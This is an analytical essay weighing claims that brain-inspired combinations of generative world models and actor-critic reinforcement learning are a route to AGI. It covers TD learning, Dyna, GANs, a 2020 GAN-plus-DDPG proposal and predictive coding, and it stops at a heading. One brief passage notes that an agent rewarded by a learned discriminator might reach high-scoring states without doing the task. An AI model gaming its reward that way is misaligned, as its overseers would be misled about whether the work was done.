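# Brain-inspired combinations of generative models and reinforcement learning as a route to AGI: the claims and the evidence

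## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. One proposed route to AGI combines a learned model that predicts how the world will behave with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers have built small agents of this kind since at least 1990, and some researchers think the design is especially promising because the brain combines the same two components.

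In its simplest form, the argument is that the brain is generally intelligent and combines a predictive model of the world with learning from reward, so building a machine the same way is a route to AGI.

Few people say outright that brain-inspired combinations of generative models and reinforcement learning are a route to AGI. *Model-based actor-critic* (Dargazany, 2020) comes close. Its subtitle adds an image-generating network to a reward-learning agent and ends with an arrow pointing to "AGI". Other papers each make part of the argument. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls learned simulators central to the pursuit of AGI and connects them to older ideas in cognitive science and neuroscience. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting the next word cannot produce general intelligence by itself, and looks to the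 functions of the brain for what is missing. It considers GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so the gap it describes needs to be measured again.

### Five claims in one argument

"A route to AGI" is a vague phrase, and at least five different claims can shelter under it.

1. Resemblance: the parts of the design do the jobs that particular brain structures do, and do them in a similar way.
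2. Performance: the part that resembles the brain makes the system work better.
3. Sufficiency: a system with this design, made large enough and trained well enough, would be generally intelligent.
4. Necessity: no system without something like this design could be generally intelligent.
5. Safety: a system that resembles the brain will, for that reason, behave in ways people can understand and live with.

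Each claim needs different evidence. Recordings from neurons can support or count against the claim that the design resembles the brain. Engineers can test whether a brain-like part improves performance by removing it or swapping it for an ordinary one (an ablation) and seeing whether the score falls. Neither result would settle whether the design is sufficient for AGI, which depends on the range of tasks a system can handle. A world model could help an agent greatly on fifty simulated control tasks and leave it useless at everything else. The claim that the design is necessary is in one way the easiest to refute, because a single generally intelligent system built without it would be enough. Safety does not follow from the other claims, since human brains have the design if anything does, and people deceive and harm one another.

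All five go well beyond the view that the brain is a good place to look for ideas. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues defend that more modest view in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argue that the space of possible designs is vast and probably holds few that work, so it makes sense to study the one example known to work. They say neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If researchers find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, that strongly supports its plausibility as a component of a general intelligence, and engineers should persist with it even if its results so far disappoint. Yet the paper calls biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". It also limits the comparison to the brain's goals and algorithms, leaving out the physical details of the cells that carry them out.

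The point about validation begins to move the modest view toward the stronger claims. It is sensible advice on where to spend research effort, but weak evidence about AGI. Although the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, it runs a great many processes at once, and finding an algorithm among them does not show that general intelligence depends on it.

### The parts of the machine

A baker who is learning to make bread without a recipe can illustrate all the components.

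A baker who tries something, tastes the loaf, and does more of whatever worked is using reinforcement learning. The baker learns from the taste how good the loaf was, but not what to change. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls this evaluative feedback and contrasts it with supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct answer and can see in which direction it went wrong. Delay makes it even harder to know what to change, because the loaf comes out of the oven hours after the kneading, and if it is bad, the fault may lie in any of a dozen steps. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem.

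An actor-critic system handles the delay by splitting the learner into two parts. The actor, or policy, chooses actions, such as kneading longer, waiting or lighting the oven. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, much as an experienced baker can prod dough and predict roughly how the loaf will turn out. These estimates give the actor feedback at every step, before the bread is baked.

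The critic's estimate has an exact meaning. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. If γ is close to 1, distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones. Everything after r₁ in the sum is just γ times the value of the next state, s′. So if the critic's estimates are right, V(s) should on average equal r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the amount by which the two differ on a given step:

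δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a perfect loaf is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the baker values freshly shaped dough at 5. The dough rises well, and the baker values the risen dough at 8. There is no bread yet, so r is 0, and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. If the dough had stayed flat, with a value of 3, δ would have been 2.7 − 5 = −2.3. In both cases the baker learns something before tasting any bread. The critic adjusts its estimate for shaped dough in proportion to δ, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it did if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. Neuroscientists use a looser term, reward prediction error, for any gap between received and expected reward. The TD error is one exact form of it.

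In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means a model that predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. A baker, for example, knows without trying it that a much hotter oven will burn the crust before the middle sets. An agent is model-based if it uses such a model to learn or to choose actions, and model-free if it doesn't.

"Generative model" is a broader term for any model that learns the structure of its data well enough to produce or predict new examples, much as someone who has seen thousands of loaves could draw a convincing new one. Such a model need not include anything about actions and their results.

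### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It has a characteristic six-layer structure, and its many areas handle the senses, movement and context. The hippocampus lies on the inner side of the temporal lobe and stores individual experiences quickly, sometimes after a single exposure. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain involved in choosing actions. Their main input structure, the striatum, receives signals from the cortex, and their output returns to the cortex through a relay called the thalamus, forming loops.

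The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, beneath the cortex, and its wiring is very uniform. According to Doya's *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999), each of its principal cells receives input from about 200,000 fibres of one type and a single fibre of another. When Doya wrote, the long-held view that the cerebellum and the basal ganglia only control movement was already losing support.

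Dopamine neurons are cells in the midbrain that release dopamine into the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas. They fire in bursts when an animal receives an unexpected reward or meets a cue that predicts a reward. Barto found their behaviour remarkably similar to that of the learning critic.

### From Craik to the present

The idea that thinking involves running a model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. This model lets it "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. For example, a person can design a bridge in the mind and know that it will bear a train, without building several to see which collapse.

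Craik liked to compare the brain to machines. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in a way that reproduces the height of the tide. Craik considered it a model because it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered for its purpose. He offered the idea that the brain models the world in this way as a hypothesis, admitted that the direct evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology was scanty, and warned that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. The warning also applies to a machine modelled on the brain. An agent with a world model and a critic may well be like the brain in some respects, but the argument for AGI requires those to be the respects that make the brain's intelligence general.

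Forty years later, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built the actor and the critic in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. These two neuron-like elements had to keep a pole upright on a movable cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. The actor searched for good pushes, using an evaluation learned by the critic that was more informative than the failure signal.

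TD learning owed much to research on animals. Hassabis and colleagues recount that an important influence was second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value a signal because it predicts another signal, which in turn predicts food. The inventors therefore built in part of the likeness between TD learning and animal learning, and that part is not independent evidence for the resemblance claim. Barto also cautioned against equating the actor with the animal, which probably contains many subsystems that learn by reinforcement, only some of which directly control its movements.

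Dyna, a family of designs that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, added a world model to the actor and critic. In Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the agent repeatedly picks an action, carries it out in either the real environment or its learned model, and observes the next state and reward. It then uses the TD error to adjust the critic and the actor. Real steps also update the model. The test maze was a six-by-nine grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one, averaging the results over 100 runs. Halfway through its second trip, the agent with no imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. The agent with 100 imagined steps per real step had by then learned good moves across much of the maze, and it generally found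 the shortest path by its fourth trip.

This is evidence for the performance claim, but only on a maze small enough for the agent to store everything in tables. Another experiment in the same paper is less favorable to the actor-critic half of the design. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked the short path and opened a longer one. The actor-critic version of Dyna almost stopped earning reward. Two versions built on Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and has no separate actor, found the new path after about 800 steps. All three versions had a learned world model and took ten imagined steps for each real one, so having a model was not enough for the actor-critic agent to adapt when the maze changed.

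In 1999, Doya proposed distinguishing the brain's large structures by how they learn instead of what they are for. On this hypothesis, the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning, and the cortex in unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without a teacher or a reward. The brain and AI lines of work were both well established by 2017, when Hassabis and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made their case. Later agents such as the Dreamer family use the Dyna idea with large neural networks, practising inside a learned model.

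The best-known backers of world models today include these:

- Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, and puts a predictive world model at the centre of a design for autonomous AI.
- Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs in San Francisco, wants AI to learn the structure of space and time as well as that of text.
- Google DeepMind develops Genie, a family of models that generate interactive environments.
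- Nvidia develops Cosmos, a set of world models for robots and other physical systems.

Some proponents give engineering reasons rather than arguing from the brain. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Li talks about light, force and the laws of physics, and LeCun describes an agent that can "predict the consequences of its own actions". If their products succeed, that will support the claim that the approach performs well, but not the claim that it resembles the brain.

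### What counts as a world model

Li, in the same article, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and LeCun says it is quickly becoming a buzzword. According to Zidan and colleagues, researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use the term narrowly, to mean a learned function that predicts the next state together with one that predicts the reward, while elsewhere in AI it can mean a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise.

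Two definitions of "world model" from 2026 differ widely. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory defines a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with finite computing resources. The team expects it to handle every kind of sensory data, and holds that understanding comes first and prediction serves it. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu applies the term to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The environment may be digital, the model need not involve actions, and Zhu treats language models as implicit world models.

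The strength of the necessity claim depends largely on how "world model" is defined. Under Zhu's definition, it is hard to imagine a generally intelligent system without a world model, so the claim is almost impossible to refute and provides almost no information about how to build one. The Shanghai definition makes the claim bolder, but a model that has learned only the dynamics of a video game does not meet that definition, so successes in games would provide little support for the claim. The argument from the brain needs a definition closer to the narrow one used in reinforcement learning, because an actor and a critic can practise on imagined experience only if the model predicts the results of actions.

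Researchers also disagree about whether a world model should be generative at all. According to the Shanghai team, LeCun holds that reconstructing the raw input is never the right objective, because a model that predicts every pixel spends its capacity on visual detail that does not matter. He thinks it should predict an abstract summary of the next state instead. The Shanghai team agree that perfect pixels are not the goal, but they value reconstruction as a check on what the summary has lost. LeCun, one of the most prominent advocates of world models, therefore rejects the generative half of the combination, at least in its usual form. The claim that this half is brain-like depends on whether the brain reconstructs its sensory input or only predicts a summary of it.

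## A worked example: the 2020 proposal to join a GAN with an actor-critic agent

In 2020, Dargazany proposed a route to AGI that combined a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic data, with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for tasks such as moving a robot arm. The GAN would provide a world model and a learned reward, and DDPG would provide the actor and the critic. Both methods were popular at the time. According to *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GANs collected more than 10,000 citations in 2020 alone.

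### How a GAN trains

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator receives either a real example or a generated one, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each of whom gets better because the other does. Both networks train on the same quantity:

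V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

Here x is a real example, z is the noise, and G(z) is the sample the generator makes from it. V is high when the discriminator assigns numbers near 1 to real examples and near 0 to generated ones. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. The generator never receives a real example and learns only from how the discriminator's output would change if the sample were slightly different.

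Suppose one kind of image turns up three times as often in the real data as in the generator's output. The best discriminator gives such images 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the generator can improve its score by making more of them. Once the generator produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in the data, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum. They also proved that training reaches it if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Training with real networks meets neither condition. If the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it can collapse into making a few samples over and over.

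Dargazany therefore prefers a variant called the Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator gives a score instead of a probability and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, within a limit on how steeply the score may change with the input.

### What the link between GANs and actor-critic methods establishes

A GAN resembles an actor-critic agent because in both, one network produces something, a second evaluates it, and the first learns only from that evaluation. In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) described a decision problem in which training a GAN is the same as training a modified actor-critic agent.

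In this problem, an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then chooses at random whether to show the actor's image or a real one, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The critic sees the image and learns to predict the reward, as a GAN's discriminator does. Three adjustments make the setup match a GAN. The actor can't observe the environment, because it could copy the real image if it saw it. The critic uses the GAN's loss instead of the usual squared error. The actor learns only in rounds when the environment shows the actor's image.

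The actor cannot affect the reward, which depends entirely on the environment's random choice, so every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. The actor keeps changing only because the critic cannot learn from examples what causes the reward. If real images have sharper edges than the actor's, the critic comes to associate sharp edges with reward, and the actor starts to produce them. Sharp edges then stop predicting reward, and the critic lowers its estimate for images that have them. In most actor-critic problems, a better action does bring more reward, and the two networks are not opponents.

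Pfau and Vinyals hoped that researchers working on either method would borrow the other's techniques for stabilizing training. Some techniques carry over, such as pausing one network when it gets too far ahead, but others may not. When they trained a GAN on a stored buffer of past samples, as actor-critic agents often do with past experience, the GAN failed to learn even simple distributions correctly.

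Dargazany goes further, arguing that if GANs and actor-critic methods are siblings, they must have a parent algorithm that includes both. GANs learn from stored data and actor-critic agents learn from live interaction, so Dargazany suggests that a method covering both might be general-purpose AI.

This confuses a method that people can apply to many problems with a system that can solve many problems. The method of least squares can fit a line to crop yields or to house prices, but the line fitted to crop yields can't be used to price a house. Pfau and Vinyals showed that one mathematical description fits two kinds of training. That link doesn't show how many tasks a single trained system could handle, or whether learning one would help it with the next. The proposed design doesn't depend on the link either. It places a GAN beside an actor-critic agent as a separate part, which an engineer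 could do even if the two methods had nothing in common.

Dargazany also gets part of the construction wrong by saying that the actor should update when a fake image earns a reward of 1. In Pfau and Vinyals's problem, a fake image always earns 0, so an actor following this rule would never learn.

### DDPG, the actor-critic half

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, designed DDPG for actions that come in degrees, such as how hard to turn a joint. The deep Q-network, an earlier method that learned to play Atari games, has to pick the best action from a list, which quickly becomes impractical for a body with many joints. An arm with seven joints and only three settings for each has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

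DDPG's critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the actor's policy from then on. For the baker, V(s) is what the dough is worth as it stands, and Q(s, a) is what it is worth if the baker now kneads it for five more minutes. After each step the critic's target is

y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

where μ(s′) is the action the actor would choose in the next state. The gap y − Q(s, a) is a TD error, and the critic learns by reducing its square. The actor does not use the TD error directly. Because the critic is a neural network, it is possible to calculate how Q would change if the action were slightly different. If a little more torque would raise Q, training shifts the actor toward more torque in states like that one.

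Large networks trained this way tend to be unstable, so DDPG uses two methods to stabilize them. A replay buffer stores the last million steps, and training samples from it at random so that a run of similar experiences does not dominate. DDPG also calculates y using slowly changing copies of the actor and critic, called target networks. Without these copies, the critic's target would shift every time the critic changed, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without them was very poor in many environments.

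DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including reaching, walking and balancing poles, with the same settings for all of them. It was less reliable in a driving game, where some runs completed a lap and others learned nothing sensible. DDPG has no world model, and each task had a separately trained network.

### The combined design

Dargazany took most of the design from a painting program. Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reproduce a picture on a blank canvas, stroke by stroke. One network predicts how the canvas will look after a given stroke, a discriminator measures how far the canvas still is from the picture, and the reward for a stroke is the improvement. Dargazany extends this scheme from canvases to environments in general. One step goes as follows:

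1. The actor receives the current state, s_t, and chooses an action, a_t.
2. The environment moves to its next state, s_t+1. The generator, which is the world model, predicts that state from s_t and a_t.
3. The discriminator scores the real next state and the generated one. It trains to tell them apart, and the generator trains to make that harder.
4. The discriminator also supplies the reward, r = L(s_t) − L(s_t+1), where L measures how far a state is from a target state. A step toward the target lowers L, so the reward is positive.
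5. The critic learns the value of states from these rewards, with r + γV(s_t+1) as its target for V(s_t). The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high reward and a valuable next state.

The world model should help in the last step. In plain DDPG, the critic must learn how an action changes the state. Here the generator predicts that change, so the critic only has to evaluate the resulting state, and training can trace the effect of a small change in the action through the generator.

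The discriminator in this design must both tell real states from generated ones and measure how close a state is to a goal. These tasks conflict because an arm pointing the wrong way is just as real as an arm pointing the right way. If a standard discriminator learned only to spot fakes, and the generator became perfect, every state would score ½ and every reward would be zero. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by training the stroke predictor separately, using supervised learning on strokes drawn by an ordinary graphics program. Their discriminator learned to distinguish a painting paired with its target from two copies of the target, so its score measured progress. Dargazany adopts the paired comparison for the reward but also wants the discriminator to train the generator, and does not explain how one network would do both.

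The reward formula appears in two forms. Huang and colleagues also use the first, given above. The second includes the discount factor, r = L(s_t) − γL(s_t+1), which can remove the agent's incentive to act. Suppose the agent starts at L = 10 and γ is 0.9. Under the first formula, an agent that goes straight to the target earns 10, and one that never moves earns nothing. Under the second, both earn 10, because the agent that never moves receives 10 − 9 = 1 at every step, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The middle terms in the discounted sum always cancel, so over an endless run every policy earns exactly L(s₀), the starting distance. Over an episode of n steps the total is L(s₀) − γⁿL(s_n), so the agent has some incentive to finish near the target, but this weakens as episodes get longer.

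### The experiment

Dargazany tested the design on Reacher, a task from Unity's *Learning Environment Examples* in which a simulated arm with two joints has to move its hand to a goal location and keep it there. The state consists of 26 numbers for the positions, rotations and velocities of the arm's two segments, and an action consists of 4 numbers for the torque on the joints. Each step with the hand in the goal location earns 0.1, and the task counts as solved at a mean reward of 30, which is equivalent to about 300 steps in the goal location.

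The agent solved Reacher in about 500 episodes with one arm and about 175 with twenty arms running at once. The twenty-arm run used more experience, about 3,500 arm-episodes (20 × 175), which is seven times as many as the single arm used.

Dargazany describes the experiments as initial and limited, meant only to check that the design could be implemented and could solve reinforcement learning tasks, and the Reacher result shows both.

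The abstract says the evaluation compares the new design with DDPG across a "wide range" of robotic and control tasks and finds similar performance, but the paper reports results only for Reacher and gives no DDPG score. Dargazany presents the claim that the new design needs fewer episodes than DDPG only as a belief. For a very rough comparison, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a hobby project in which plain DDPG solved a twenty-arm Reacher in 104 episodes. That version of the task had 33 state variables instead of 26, and small differences in settings can matter a great deal, so the comparison doesn't show that plain DDPG is better, but it also gives no reason to think the GAN helped.

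The experiment also left a large part of the design untested. Dargazany says that the simulator supplied the reward, and leaves learning without that reward to future work. The experiment therefore did not show whether a discriminator could replace the simulator as the source of reward, under either formula.

The paper leaves to future work much of what would be needed to support the arrow to AGI in its title, including whether skill transfers from one task to another in the same environment. Reacher could not have tested this, since Dargazany describes the tasks in these simulators as independent, with no knowledge to carry between them. Also left to future work are whether the design is "compatible and plausible with the brain" and whether the brain does any adversarial learning at all. Yet Dargazany assigns the actor, generator, discriminator and critic to particular brain areas in the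 same paper and writes, "I highly believe this is how our brain functions".

Huang and colleagues offer better evidence that a learned model can help. On photographs of celebrities, their agent's paintings were 20 times closer to the target in pixel distance than plain DDPG's and 5 times closer than an improved DDPG's. Training on the discriminator's scores also helped, bringing agents closer to the target in pixel distance than training on pixel distance itself.

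But painting is unusually easy to model. A given stroke always has the same effect, the canvas's state is fully visible, and a graphics program can generate as many training strokes as needed. Dargazany acknowledges that highly random environments, or ones where objects hide one another, could be much harder. Huang and colleagues also did not train their stroke predictor adversarially, so their result is not evidence for using a GAN as the world model.

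### Do actor-critic methods always find the best policy?

Dargazany writes that GANs have no proof of convergence, while actor-critic methods provably reach the optimal policy in any Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a problem in which actions affect both the reward and the next state. This argument is wrong, though it is the closest the paper comes to a theoretical case for generality.

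Dargazany cites a proof from *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, in which Konda and Tsitsiklis write that "one cannot expect to prove convergence to a globally optimal policy". They prove that the slope of performance, as a function of the actor's parameters, approaches zero. Similarly, a hiker in fog who always walks uphill will eventually reach level ground, but it may be the top of a small hill next to a mountain. The proof also assumes that the critic is a weighted sum of features suited to the actor, and that the actor learns more slowly than the critic. Their later and more general paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the same kind of guarantee.

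Stronger results exist for particular algorithms. *A constrained optimization perspective on actor critic algorithms* (Prashanth, Prasad and colleagues, 2015) presents an actor-critic method that provably converges to an optimal policy. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) covers other results showing convergence to the global optimum, some of them for softmax policies, a common type. When the actor and critic are neural networks, however, *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) proves convergence only to a point where the slope is zero.

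DDPG falls outside Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem because its critic is a deep network. Lillicrap and colleagues say plainly that such networks remove any guarantee of convergence. (They also did not use DDPG to play Atari games from raw video, as Dargazany writes at one point. That was the deep Q-network.)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that GANs converge in an idealised setting, but their proof does not cover GANs as people actually train them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the usual training methods as practical ones that do not solve the game exactly. The actor-critic agent is no more dependable than the GAN in this respect, since both have convergence proofs only for simplified cases and not for the deep networks in this design. Engineers often use methods without guarantees, so the lack of a proof is no reason to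 reject the design, but its generality has to be tested by experiment.

### What the Reacher result says about the five claims

The performance result shows that the whole system can learn one task, but there was no ablation to test whether the generator or the discriminator contributed.

A score on Reacher does not depend on whether the design resembles the brain, so the result is not evidence of resemblance. Plain DDPG also solves the task, and a method that nobody would compare to a brain might solve it too.

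One arm with one kind of goal provides very little evidence that the combination is sufficient for AGI. DDPG had already learned more than 20 tasks in 2015 without being generally intelligent.

The hobby project suggests that Reacher does not require a GAN. It leaves open whether AGI would require another kind of world model.

The experiment measured only reward, not safety. However, the untested plan to learn the reward raises a safety question. A GAN's generator learns to produce whatever the discriminator classifies as real. An actor rewarded by a discriminator has a similar incentive, and it might find states that score well without completing the task.

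## The generative model: does the brain learn by predicting its inputs?

The main case for a generative model in the brain comes from predictive coding, the theory that each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it (closer to the senses) and learns from the errors. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is near the bottom of the visual hierarchy and responds to simple features such as edges, while higher areas respond to larger and more complex ones. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version of the theory, a model of the visual cortex, in 1999.

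### How predictive coding works

Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, set out the model in full. Each level holds an estimate, r, of what is causing its input, and synaptic weights, U, turn that estimate into a prediction. In the simplest case, with one neuron and one input, a cycle goes as follows:

1. The level sends its prediction, Ur, down.
2. The level below subtracts the prediction from its actual activity, I, and sends the error back up: e = I − Ur.
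3. The level above sends down its own prediction, r_td, of what r should be.
4. The level changes its estimate to reduce both mismatches: r ← r + k₁[Ue/σ² + (r_td − r)/σ_td²]
5. Once the estimate has settled, the weights change slightly: U ← U + k₂er/σ²

The constants k₁ and k₂ set the speed of each change, and k₂ is much smaller. Fast changes in activity therefore work out what is there now, and slow changes in the synapses learn what the world is usually like. σ² and σ_td² measure how noisy the two signals are, so a noisier signal counts for less. (The full model also has terms that keep the estimate and the weights from growing too large.)

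For example, suppose r is the estimated strength of an edge in one small patch of an image, I is the contrast in that patch, U = 2, I = 10, k₁ = 0.1, and both noise values are 1. The level above has information about the rest of the edge and predicts an r of 3, so the estimate starts there. The prediction sent down is 2 × 3 = 6, and the error sent back up is 10 − 6 = 4. The estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 3.8. On the next cycle, the error from below is 2.4, which raises the estimate by 0.48, while the level above lowers it by 0.08, giving 4.2. The estimate then rises to 4.4 and 4.5 and settles at 4.6, where the push from below and the pull from above balance.

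The prediction is now 9.2, which leaves an error of 0.8. If k₂ is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × 0.8 × 4.6, or about 0.04. The next time the estimate is 4.6, the prediction will be about 9.4, a little closer to 10. In fog, σ² might be 4 instead of 1, and the estimate would settle at 4.0, closer to the value predicted by the level above.

Each synapse in this model changes according to local signals. This makes the learning rule more plausible for a brain than backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, which carries errors back from the output through every layer. Rao, Sathish and colleagues note in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) that the two methods produce the same weight changes under certain assumptions.

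When Rao and Ballard trained their network on patches of natural images, its first-level weights came to resemble the edge detectors in V1. The model also offered an explanation of endstopping, in which a V1 neuron responds strongly to a short bar but weakly, or not at all, to a longer one. In the model, the neuron's response is the error in a prediction made by the level above. A short piece of edge in a natural scene usually belongs to a longer edge, so the higher level predicts the middle of a long bar with little error but predicts a short, isolated bar badly.

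In the 1999 simulations, "predicting" an image meant reconstructing one already in front of the network, not forecasting the next one. This makes the network a generative model, but not a world model in the narrow sense used in reinforcement learning. A later version adds weights, V, that turn the present estimate into a forecast of the next one. Jiang and Rao point out that if such a network ignores its input errors, it can run forward by itself and simulate what might happen. This is close to an agent practicing inside a world model, provided the forecast also depends on the agent's action. Further extensions add actions, and one of them, active predictive coding, also gives each cortical area a policy.

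### Variational autoencoders and free energy

Predictive coding has a close relative in machine learning, the variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, compresses an input into a probability distribution over short codes, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the input from a code. Marino (2020), in *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections*, traces both methods to a common origin and the same mathematical framework. Jiang and Rao express the shared goal as minimizing

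F = KL(q(r|I) ‖ p(r)) + α × average squared prediction error

Here p(r) is the prior, the probability of each cause before any input arrives, and q(r|I) is the system's belief about the cause after the input arrives. KL measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and α sets how much the prediction error counts. A low F means the system explains its input well without relying on causes that are unlikely under the prior.

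Rao and Ballard's network takes several cycles to find the single best estimate, whereas an autoencoder's encoder produces a whole distribution in one pass. The GAN in Dargazany's design is less similar, because its generator never compares a sample with a particular input. Evidence that the cortex computes prediction errors is therefore not evidence that it trains like a GAN.

F is also the "free energy" in neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which Jiang and Rao describe as an account of brain function in which the brain minimizes F. According to the Alignment Forum's *Predictive Processing* entry, active inference extends the idea from perception to action, and the free-energy principle extends it further, to every system that maintains a separation from its environment.

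Critics complain that an idea this broad can fit almost any result. In active inference, goals are prior expectations, and an animal acts to make them come true. Researchers can explain why a mouse runs to a piece of cheese by assuming its prior favors eating cheese, or why it runs away by assuming a different prior. Unless they fix the prior before they watch the mouse, neither outcome counts against the theory. *Against predictive processing: From flexibility to pseudoscientific vacuity* attacks the whole family of theories on similar grounds.

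One answer is to separate the principle from specific proposals about neurons. Friston (2019), in *Waves of prediction*, distinguishes the principles of predictive processing from the "process theories" that accompany them, and says that neuroscientists commit to the process theories to varying degrees. This is a reasonable defense, because a process theory can be wrong about which cells do what while the principle still holds. But it also means that evidence that an AI design resembles the brain has to come from the process theories. The principle can't support that claim, because someone could describe even an ordinary reward-seeking agent as minimizing free energy, by treating the states it finds rewarding as the ones it expects.

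### Neurons that respond to a mismatch

In a much-copied 2012 experiment, Keller and colleagues put mice in a virtual reality where running speed controlled how fast a pattern flowed past. Occasionally the pattern stopped briefly while the mouse kept running. Neurons in layer 2/3, an upper layer of V1, responded to the stop. They responded less when a stationary mouse watched the same stop, which suggests that they were comparing what the mouse saw with what its running should have produced.

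Mismatch responses seem to depend on experience too. Widmer and colleagues (2022) describe a study in which mice raised from birth without any link between their movement and what they saw had no mismatch responses. The responses emerged only after the mice first experienced the normal link. Solyga and colleagues (2025) found similar responses in the auditory cortex when they broke the link between running and sound, but not when they broke only the link between running and vision.

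Other experiments break a pattern that unfolds over time. In *Predictive computations in the primary visual cortex* (2018), Homann, Berry and colleagues recorded 150 to 250 V1 neurons at once while mice watched a repeating sequence of images. About 98% of the neurons became much quieter within a few repeats, then responded briefly when an image broke the sequence. The other 2% or so became more active as the sequence repeated.

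This apparent prediction error could simply be adaptation, in which neurons respond less to a stimulus they have just received. If a mouse sees the same image again and again, the neurons tuned to that image adapt and the neurons tuned to other images do not. A new image then produces a large response even if nothing in the brain predicted the old one. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by Aizenbud, Audette and dozens of colleagues, recommends a control in which the new image appears just as rarely, but among many different images, so that it breaks no pattern. A larger response in the original sequence than in the control is then better evidence of a prediction error.

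Omitting a stimulus avoids some of these problems, since there is no new stimulus for fresh neurons to respond to. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions of sounds in a predictable sequence* (2025) reports responses to omitted sounds. But Aizenbud and colleagues warn that a neuron that a sound normally inhibits may become more active when the sound is missing, without having predicted anything.

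The running experiments also have a rival explanation. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice stripes that moved and sometimes stopped, independently of how fast the mice were running. V1 neurons still responded strongly to the stops, and more strongly when the mice were running. The responses were largest for stripes at each neuron's preferred angle, and the neurons that responded were more likely to prefer slow movement. A neuron that prefers slow stripes and becomes more excitable during running would respond to a sudden stop without comparing its input with a prediction.

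This explanation fits the results from mice raised without normal visual feedback less well, because a preference for slow movement should not depend on whether running controls the scene. But the unusual rearing could also have changed the neurons' preferences, so the result is inconclusive.

### A test that separates surprise from adaptation

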